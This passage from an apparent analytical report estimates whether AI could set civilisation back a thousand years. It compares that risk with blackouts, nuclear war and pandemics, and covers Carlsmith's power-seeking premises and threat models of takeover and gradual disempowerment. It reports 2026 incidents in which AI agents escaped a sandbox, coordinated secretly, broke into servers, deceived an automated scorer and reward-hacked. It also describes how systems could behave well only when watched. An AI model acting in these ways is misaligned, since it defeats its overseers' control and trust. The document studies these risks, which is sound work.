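Sienicki and Sienicki call attention to this kind of correlated failure. As an invented example, suppose there are ten regional grids, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on one AI system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that stops them all, the chance that all ten fail rises to about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from sharing the system, even though the system is fifty times less likely to fail than any single grid.

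### What a long worldwide blackout would do

Water would be an early problem, because pumps and treatment plants need electricity and many cities store only enough clean water for a short time. Sewage would also back up. Hospitals and telephone networks have generators, but fuel deliveries would soon fail because refineries and filling stations need power too.

Food would take longer to run out, and how long would depend on stocks and the time of year. Refrigeration would stop first, then processing and most long-distance transport. Factories would stop making fertiliser, and farmers would lack fuel for tractors. On Rodriguez's figures, farming without industrial inputs could feed at most about three billion of the more than eight billion people alive today. A blackout that lasted through one or two harvests could therefore put about five billion lives at risk, and many people would die before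 the survivors had reorganised farming.

Restoring electricity after a worldwide blackout would be harder if equipment were damaged, because factories need electricity to make replacement parts. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely, and engineers restored nearly all of it by the next morning using hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco. In a worldwide blackout, no country could draw power from its neighbours. Engineers would need a *black start*, in which stations that can start without outside electricity, such as many hydroelectric ones, supply power to restart the others. This might take days or weeks if the equipment were intact and staff could communicate.

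Replacing damaged equipment would take much longer. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and customers often wait more than a year even in normal times. Suppose an attack destroyed 5,000 of them and the world's factories could at first make only 300 a year. At that rate, replacing them all would take about 17 years. If output doubled every two years as power returned, it would take between six and seven. These figures are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that would make replacement take centuries. People could also restore some electricity much sooner by connecting power stations directly to nearby towns and factories.

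A blackout of several years could kill billions of people without causing a thousand-year setback, because the survivors would still have books, scrap metal, dams and many trained engineers. A setback that long would require famine and fighting to destroy most of the survivors' engineering skills, or someone to keep attacking as people rebuilt. The most important estimate is how long it would take to restore power. If a serious regional blackout with damaged equipment took decades to repair despite outside help, estimates in years would be much too optimistic.

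The variety of the world's power grids has so far given them good protection against a single attack on all of them. They use different equipment, belong to different companies and often have no connection to one another. This variety helps partly because adapting an attack to each system takes a lot of skilled work. AI could do much of that work cheaply, and the systems could become more alike if they use the same AI tools. Defenders can also use AI, and they can disconnect equipment or switch it by hand. On balance, AI makes large blackouts more likely, but there is little evidence that it could make a worldwide one last for years.

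### AI in nuclear decisions

AI could make a nuclear war more likely or more destructive. Let *W* be the probability of a nuclear war and *S* the probability that such a war causes a thousand-year setback. The risk of such a setback from nuclear war is *W* × *S*. Suppose that without AI, *W* is 1% and *S* is 5%, and that AI raises them to 1.2% and 6%. The risk then rises from 0.05% to 0.072%, so AI adds 0.022 percentage points, a little under half the original risk. Attributing the whole 0.072% to AI would overstate its contribution by a factor of more than three.

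RAND examined how AI might start a nuclear war in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in May 2025. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes three possibilities from it:

- A government deliberately gives AI a role in nuclear decisions.
- False information from AI persuades leaders that they need to strike.
- An AI system gains unauthorised control of the systems that govern nuclear weapons.

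Using AI in early-warning systems could make nuclear war either less or more likely. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. An AI system might have recognised the error too, perhaps more reliably. But if officers got used to a system that was nearly always right, they might be less willing to overrule it when it was wrong. Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think, but it can also lead their rivals to expect a faster response.

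Using AI for targeting could make nuclear war more likely even if AI never controlled a nuclear weapon. Countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after an attack. If AI helped a rival find these missiles, a government might fear losing them and decide to launch first. It might fear this even if the rival's system didn't work very well, since neither side could safely test it.

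False information requires even less access. The Sociable reports that RAND distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary's intentions, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data. Even if only humans can order a launch, they could make a terrible decision because the information on their screens is wrong. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not address the information that leads to that decision.

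Once a war had begun, AI could make it worse by identifying more targets or by speeding up attacks so much that leaders had too little time to negotiate. Attacks on communications could prevent commanders from receiving an order to stop. But more accurate targeting might also let governments use fewer or smaller weapons and avoid cities. Which effect is larger depends on military plans that governments keep secret.

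Researchers cannot test AI's effect in a real nuclear crisis as they can in laboratory work, so the evidence on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war comes mainly from scenarios, past false alarms and simulations. Any estimate of that effect is therefore much less certain than an estimate of AI's effect on a laboratory task. Records of exercises in which officers wrongly accepted or rejected AI warnings would help, but armed forces have little reason to publish them.

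The most serious doubt is whether AI adds much to the danger of nuclear war, which has existed for eighty years. Governments have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons, and every nuclear power has procedures to prevent an accidental launch. Those procedures are good protection against an AI system that tries to launch missiles by itself. They protect less well against false data or a government's fear of losing its hidden weapons, because in those cases an authorised person gives the order. Nuclear war could also set civilisation back more easily than the other routes, because it destroys cities and industry directly and may cool the climate. A small increase in its probability could therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of ordinary cyberattacks.

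### What RAND's extinction scenarios imply for a setback

RAND's report is the study that comes closest to testing all these dangers together, although it is about extinction rather than a setback to civilisation. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

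The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They could not rule out extinction through disease. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

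Ordinary global warming did not meet the team's test for extinction either. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, RAND's report accepts this as a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

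These results are less reassuring about a thousand-year setback than about extinction. Vermeer says the team did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. The disease scenario falls short of extinction because 800,000 people survive, about as many as in Rodriguez's most severe case, where the chance of a long setback is high. A smaller release of the same industrial gases might leave people alive near the poles but make farming very difficult elsewhere for many centuries. A pandemic or blackout usually would not do such lasting damage. The main obstacle is that someone would have to run a vast chemical industry for long enough without governments noticing what it was producing.

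The RAND team also concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without humans. People who misuse AI could supply the aim and much of the physical access. The AI system would not have to keep running after society collapsed, because setting civilisation back does not require killing the survivors. A setback also may not require deliberate intent, which RAND concluded extinction would. Leaders could set civilisation back by thousands of years in a nuclear war that they had expected to remain limited.

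*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such dangers, argues that RAND tested too few routes to extinction, because a system much more intelligent than people might find one that the team had not considered. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have shown that extinction is nearly impossible, but it is not evidence that another route exists. One commenter asked for a concrete example, and the reply does not give a detailed one.

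Its stronger argument is that taking control does not require killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. Whoever gained control of the world this way could decide later what to do with its people. A quick surrender would make a thousand-year setback less likely, though, because it would leave most farms, factories and engineers in place.

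## Disasters caused by AI systems that people no longer control

When people misuse an AI system, they supply the aim. To explain a disaster caused by loss of control, someone has to show why a system would act against the wishes of the people who built it and why they would fail to stop it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel on AI used the term in September 2026 for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition covers events as small as a company losing control of one program for an afternoon. A loss of control could set civilisation back a thousand years only if it involved systems that affect the whole world and continued long enough to cause lasting damage.

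### The argument step by step

The argument that this could happen has five steps.

1. Some AI systems become better than the best people at work that brings power, such as science, hacking, strategy and persuasion.
2. These systems pursue goals over long tasks. A "goal" here means the result that a system's actions steadily bring closer, and implies nothing about feelings.
3. Some of these goals differ from the ones the developers intended.
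4. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the systems act to gain and keep them.
5. People fail to correct the systems in time.

The third step follows from how developers train modern AI. They reward behaviour they can measure instead of writing a system's goals line by line, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. If developers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to write good code or to make the tests pass by any available means. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it has a chance to alter the tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the condition that some systems can distinguish training from use. Such a system could behave well whenever its developers were checking.

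Researchers call the fourth step *instrumental convergence*. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates it with a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An advanced machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The goal is harmless, but there is no obvious limit to how much computing power would help. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but stress that it depends on the system and its constraints. For example, a program that stops after answering one short request has no use for extra servers.

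### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this argument into six premises about the years to 2070 and gives each a probability. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It considers AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and model the effects of having power over people. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment published superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists them beside Carlsmith's own. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

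| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
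| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | About 5% | About 0.2% |

Carlsmith's total comes from

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total varied from about 1% to about 40%, and he described his estimates as unstable.

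The superforecasters thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but they also thought people much more likely to contain them. The two sides differed most on the fifth premise, that people would fail to regain control after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought the outlook would be dire by then and gave this a 40% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 5%. He changed his estimate only a little in response, because their written arguments did not persuade him and their skill at forecasting decades ahead is unproven. He also noted that the last premise is partly a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record is less relevant.

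Multiplying premises can make a risk look too small. The superforecasters gave a 1% probability to all six together, about five times the product of their separate estimates. This may be because people judging a later premise find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, developers and governments would have made serious mistakes, and they might well make more. Carlsmith warns of this problem and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. Some reviewers would rather ask what has to go right for the world to become safe, since listing what must go wrong makes safety look like the default. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, responded in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's 5% was much too low.

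Carlsmith's intermediate results are more useful than his total for estimating the chance of a thousand-year setback. His first four premises imply a 13.5% chance that systems seeking power cause at least a trillion dollars of damage. Adding the fifth gives a 5.4% chance that people permanently lose power. The difference, about 8%, covers cases in which AI systems do great damage and people regain control. Nearly all of these cases would be far less severe than a collapse, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But the 8% would also cover a war that people won against AI systems after losing most of their industry, which Carlsmith's total leaves out. Because the total would also count a future in which AI systems ran the world's factories better than people ever had, it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of a setback.

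Carlsmith's estimate is several years old, and developments since then mostly concern the first two premises. In 2021 he gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build such systems, mainly because planning might not be very useful for most tasks. Companies now sell agents that plan and act over many steps, which makes that doubt much weaker. Evidence on the later premises is harder to interpret.

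### AI that improves AI

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to correct it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI could speed up its own development. It can help write better AI software, design better chips and manufacture more of them, and each improvement may produce a system that is better at making the next one. They think the early stages may already be under way, because AI agents now do so much of the programming in AI development. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

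Suppose developers need a year to discover and correct a serious fault in a system's goals. If a new generation of AI appears once a year, they are one generation behind. If AI-assisted research shortens that to two months, they are six generations behind, even though they work as fast as before. These numbers are invented, but they show why Carlsmith considers rapid improvement one of the main ways in which correction could fail. Sienicki and Sienicki express the same concern as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

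G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here *C*_AI is what AI systems can do and *C*_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. There is no agreed way to measure either, so the formula can guide thinking but cannot give a numerical result. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a growing gap does not prove that people have lost control, because safeguards may have been stronger than necessary at first. A constant gap can also be dangerous if the safeguards were inadequate from the start.

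Sceptics reply that ideas are only one part of technological progress. Rendall and colleagues report the objection that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. A faster AI researcher would still have to wait for a chip factory, which costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. This is a strong reason to doubt that the physical world would change within weeks, but it applies less to software, because developers can copy a better program to existing computers in minutes.

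Competition could weaken people's control of AI even if progress were slower. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety, because each would fear the other's lead more than its own mistakes. Carlsmith describes similar pressure on companies. If making a system safe takes time or reduces its performance, careful developers fall behind careless ones unless governments make them all follow the same rules.

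### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents found unapproved ways to communicate, exploited software flaws and used exposed passwords to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full administrative access to one. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

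METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated the incident with the research group Redwood Research. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, METR found that 1,206 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs in order to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed, agents disguised their commands to deceive an automated scorer rather than a person.

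Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists other cases from the same year. Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment and accessed the systems of three real organisations. In May a Gemini model broke into three companies by guessing passwords and using exposed ones. Tribune Online attributes such cases mainly to excessive permissions, faulty infrastructure and *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended.

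These cases support the middle steps of the argument. The agents worked through long tasks, pursued a high score in ways their developers had not intended, and, because it helped, gained access that nobody had given them. Carlsmith suggested in 2021 that copies of one system might cooperate much better than groups of people, and the agents' coordination on the message board is an early sign of that. The evidence on correction is mixed. OpenAI's barriers failed and it noticed late, but it then contained the agents, and investigators could work out what had happened from the records.

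The cases are weak evidence that an AI system could gain lasting control over anything important. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off. The test had asked them to hack, so only their choice of target was surprising. OpenAI called the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it anthropomorphises the agents and hides more important issues. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes the break-in more seriously. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the agents had taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. These views are compatible, because people can lose control of an agent that isn't rebelling against them.

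Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and the takeover would leave farms, power stations and engineers in place.

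On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no damage was done. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from a safety measure, training meant to help models resist *prompt injections* (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). People can also mistakenly blame uncontrolled AI for other failures. When systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration that month, an American cabinet secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed instead to a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

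So far, these incidents can be seen either as early forms of the danger or as ordinary failures in testing. A system that kept running on computers it had obtained for itself, after its owners had tried to shut it down, would be much harder to dismiss as a testing failure. If agents became far more capable over several years and their attempts to keep running in this way always failed quickly, anyone who had treated July 2026 as the start of a takeover would have overestimated the risk.

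### Whether intelligence is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a well-known sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations can change, as electricity did over several decades, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people can limit what a system is able to affect, however capable it becomes. They think a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger the world would probably fail at smaller jobs first, so nobody would trust it with larger ones.

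Carlsmith accepts much of this. He lists what a system would need to gain power, and most of it is hard to obtain.

- It would need computers to run copies of itself, and other people own them and want to use them.
- It would need to hide, but factories and laboratories are conspicuous.
- It would need physical work, which means controlling robots or paying, persuading or threatening people.
- Its hacking would have to defeat the defences of its own time, which may use AI too.

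An AI system that seeks power would have to wait for experiments when doing scientific research. Other AI systems might compete with it or help people stop it. Carlsmith therefore does not assume that such a system will gain power.

The main reply is that people may hand over much of this power voluntarily. A system could earn money by providing useful services, and companies would have good commercial reasons to connect it to factories, vehicles and power grids. The more people automate, the less human labour a system needs. Testing systems on smaller jobs first is a good safeguard against incompetence, but a poor one against a system that behaves well until it has more access. The Hugging Face attack also weakens the assumption that people decide how much access a system has, at least on computer networks, but it doesn't weaken the sceptics' best argument, which is about physical resources.

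People have sometimes given up profitable technologies. Carlsmith cites the decline of nuclear power after several accidents and the rejection of human cloning, and he expects that a frightening AI accident could lead to new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. His counterexample is climate change, which governments still haven't solved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. People are more likely to act on warnings when a danger is sudden and they can easily see who caused it, and both might be true of an AI accident.

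### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse. She imagines a 2040 in which false information has made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might have coped with any one of these problems, but together they leave institutions so fragile that a modest disturbance spreads from one institution to the next.

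Bales (2025) develops a similar idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system seeks unlimited resources. A catastrophe then requires AI to cause several kinds of harm that make one another much worse and are together enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong.

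In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without a collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced human workers, companies and governments could do without people and would have less reason to provide what people want. Voters could object, but AI-run companies could use their wealth to influence voters and politicians.

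Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay at least as rich as they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is very wealthy overall, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains that people depend on might disappear because serving people was no longer profitable. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in extinction, even if no AI system ever planned a takeover.

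In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such accounts underestimate resistance. In the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, each change strengthens the next and hardly anything counteracts them. Jedlička expects people to notice these changes, organise and fight over them, which could slow or reverse the spread of AI. This makes a smooth, permanent decline less likely. But it may not make a setback less likely, because Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's lead in AI could start a war between major powers. Such conflicts could cause a disaster while people still controlled AI.

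The main weakness of the accumulative argument for a thousand-year setback is that it does not explain why survivors would take so long to rebuild. Fragile institutions and a final shock could explain why civilisation collapses, but distrust, unemployment and insecure software do not ruin the soil or destroy the books that survivors would need to recover.

### Setback, replacement or extinction

In most accounts of people losing control of AI, AI systems end up in charge or everyone dies. Some of these outcomes would also set civilisation back, depending on who can use the industry that remains.

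| Outcome | Industry | People | Thousand-year setback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable replacement | AI systems run it, partly for people | Live well without real influence | No |
| Hostile or indifferent replacement | AI systems run it for other purposes | Survive with little land, energy or machinery | Yes, if it lasts a thousand years |
| Extinction | May continue or stop | None survive | No |
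| Collapse | Stops almost everywhere | Some survive | Yes, if recovery takes that long |

An AI system needs chips, electricity and spare parts, and at present people make and maintain all of them. If it destroyed the society that supplied these things, it would soon stop working. A system with long-term goals would therefore have reason to avoid a collapse and keep industry running until it no longer needed people. After that, it could replace or kill them without losing anything it depended on. By this reasoning, a capable system that succeeded in its plans would rarely cause a general collapse. Collapse would be more likely if a system misjudged what it needed, if it had a short-term goal, or if people fought back.

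A struggle between people and AI systems could destroy industry even if neither side intended to. People might bomb data centres and power stations, and AI systems might use biological weapons, drones or attacks on food and water. Carlsmith notes that AI systems would have some advantages in such a war, because disease would not affect them, they could store copies of themselves in many places, and they might have no obvious location to retaliate against. People would have an advantage because most of the world's infrastructure suits human bodies and needs. The war would set civilisation back a thousand years only under the same conditions as any other war.

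People might also cause the damage by shutting AI down. Carlsmith mentions an extreme "reset", such as turning off the internet or destroying every computer, if a system has made too many copies of itself to remove. This would stop payments, disrupt deliveries and disable much of the equipment that controls power grids, so a hurried reset could cause the same kind of famine as a long blackout. But people got from the first electronic computers to today's in only about eighty years, without any textbooks to follow. Survivors who kept their engineers and libraries would probably need decades to rebuild, or perhaps a century or two if many people had died.

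A shutdown of AI systems would do more harm as people came to depend on them more. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does so. After fifty years, few doctors, farmers or engineers might be able to work without AI, so a shutdown would remove machines and practical knowledge at once. Even so, survivors with working farms and good books could relearn much of that knowledge within a few generations. Regular tests of whether hospitals, farms and power companies can operate for a month without AI would help track this danger. If they increasingly could not, an estimate based on today's skills would understate the danger of a shutdown.

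Fear of AI might also slow recovery. After a narrow escape, people might ban advanced computers for centuries and never regain today's capacity, even though they could. Whether that counts as a setback or a choice is debatable. Repeated AI disasters would not normally prevent recovery, which here means regaining today's level. Systems capable of taking over the world do not exist yet, so survivors would reach that level before they could build one and lose control again. The exception would be if saved software and research allowed them to build dangerous AI with less industry than exists today.

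The clearest route to a thousand-year setback is an AI system that stops people from rebuilding. It might have no reason to kill scattered farmers who posed no threat, but good reason to destroy any power station or chip factory that could help them challenge it. People could then remain at a preindustrial level for as long as the system lasted, whereas pandemics and blackouts usually leave no lasting obstacle to recovery. This route also requires more of the system than any other, because the system would have to maintain its own machines for centuries without human help while leaving people alive. Nobody has shown that an AI system could maintain even one chip factory on its own.

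Carlsmith's premises do not determine how the risk from lost control divides among replacement, extinction and setbacks. Reasoning about what AI systems need suggests that setbacks are the least likely of the three, but it assumes that the systems plan well. Asking who would be running the power stations ten years later helps turn a probability of lost control into a probability of a setback. If AI systems were running them, the type of outcome would depend on whether people could use the electricity. If people were running them, recovery would probably have begun. If nobody was, the outcome would depend on how many survivors still knew how to restart them.

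## Putting pandemics, nuclear war and climate change to the same test

A fair comparison has to judge the older hazards by the same conditions as AI. For each hazard, we need to know how many people could die, whether industry and food production would fail across the world, and whether the damage would last for centuries or keep returning. The estimates here leave AI out, because a pandemic or war that AI helped to cause would otherwise be counted under both AI and the older hazard.

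### Natural pandemics

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, or between 1% and 5.5% of a world population of about 1.8 billion. The commonly used figure of 50 million is just under 3%. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population. Even the highest estimate for 1918 is only slightly more than half of the forecasters' 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

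Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used four centuries of records to estimate how often such epidemics happen. They put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 2% a year. For one as intense as the 1918 flu, their estimate varied from 0.3% to 1.9% a year, because new diseases have emerged much more often in some periods than in others. If those rates held until 2100, the chance of at least one more pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would be nearly 80%, and the chance of another as intense as the 1918 flu would be between 20% and 76%. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, estimated in 2021 that the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was slightly higher, at 2.5% to 3.3% a year.

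Nothing in those records killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so any estimate of the probability of that has to extend the curve beyond the data. One reason to extend it is that epidemic sizes vary enormously, and the worst on record is unlikely to be the worst possible. Another is that air travel spreads disease faster than steamships did. But the curve doesn't account for biology or medicine. A virus that kills most of its hosts quickly has less time to spread, and people in 1918 had no influenza vaccine and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed. If a new disease spread as easily as influenza and killed a tenth of the people it infected despite modern care, anyone who had dismissed the extended curve would have to reconsider.

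The closest historical case to a far worse toll is the Americas after 1492. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 60 million people lived there before Europeans arrived and that some 90% of them were gone a century later, a loss of roughly a tenth of the world's population. Smallpox, measles and influenza struck one after another among people with no immunity, while conquest and enslavement kept communities from recovering. This shows that several diseases combined with violence can do much more damage than a single outbreak. However, the collapse took generations, and no population today is so completely unexposed to the rest of the world's diseases.

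### Machines without people to run them

A pandemic leaves machines and buildings intact, as the Black Death did, but they are useless if nobody comes to work. Many modern systems also depend on small groups of specialists. In spring 2020 the operator of New York State's power grid had 37 control-room staff live at its sites because it could not easily replace them. American pork plants lost about 40% of their slaughter capacity at the worst point that spring, although only a minority of workers were ill at any one time.

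Overall, though, production held up well. World economic output fell by about 3% in 2020, and the world's farmers harvested a record cereal crop. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020) estimate that the 1918 pandemic reduced output per person by about 6% in a typical country, a serious recession but far from a collapse.

Neither disease was frightening enough to show what would happen if going to work carried a high risk of death. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 is a better guide, since it killed about 40% of known patients. It infected well under 1% of people in the three worst-hit countries, but markets closed and farm workers stayed home. The 2014 rice harvest fell by an estimated 12% in Liberia and 8% in Sierra Leone. People kept farming, but a disease that infected half the population would give them much more reason to stop. It would also leave no unaffected countries to send doctors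 and food.

Still, because outbreaks end and leave the world's equipment in place, a natural pandemic is a poor candidate for a thousand-year setback.

### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pathogen might avoid some of the limits on a natural one. Natural selection favours strains that spread, whether or not they kill, while a weapons designer could select for both transmissibility and lethality.

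Past cases cannot show how often deliberate pandemics happen, because nobody is known to have caused one. But states have tried to build biological weapons, and laboratories leak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to one from the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world, most likely because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. However, a contagious weapon also threatens the country that uses it, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to kill anyone with anthrax despite having money and trained scientists.

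The most worrying case for recovery is a pathogen that does not go away. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The natural predators of bacteria might not recognise them either. A mirror bacterium that established itself in soil could damage farming for as long as it survived there, which would meet the condition for a very long setback that an ordinary pandemic fails. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. It would make sense to estimate this risk separately, because combining it with ordinary pandemics would hide how nearly all the danger of a very long setback comes from a small share of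 cases.

### How a nuclear war could cause famine

Nuclear weapons destroy cities directly, but most of the deaths in the worst projections come from hunger. The famine would follow from a chain of events:

1. Heat from the explosions sets cities on fire, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings and fuel lines.
2. The fires produce black soot. Rain usually clears soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, sunlight heats the particles and lifts them higher, and they can stay there for years.
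3. The soot blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly and rainfall declines.
4. Crops ripen too slowly or die of cold, with the greatest losses in the northern countries that export much of the world's grain.
5. Exporters keep their food, and countries that depend on imports starve even if their own harvests survive.

Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the later steps by running climate, crop and fishery models with six different amounts of soot. Four of the six cases show how widely the results vary.

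| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

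The first three cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war involving the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. In the smallest case, crop calories fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The average temperature over cropland drops by up to 14.8°C. During the last ice age, the world as a whole was about 5°C cooler than it is now.

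The famine figures also depend on human behaviour. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops, that people use up stored food in the first year, and that half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assume that each country gives some people enough to live on and the rest nothing. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot could lead to 2.5 billion deaths from starvation. If countries instead shared food equally, households wasted none and all livestock grain went to people, the same amount of soot would in principle leave enough food for everyone.

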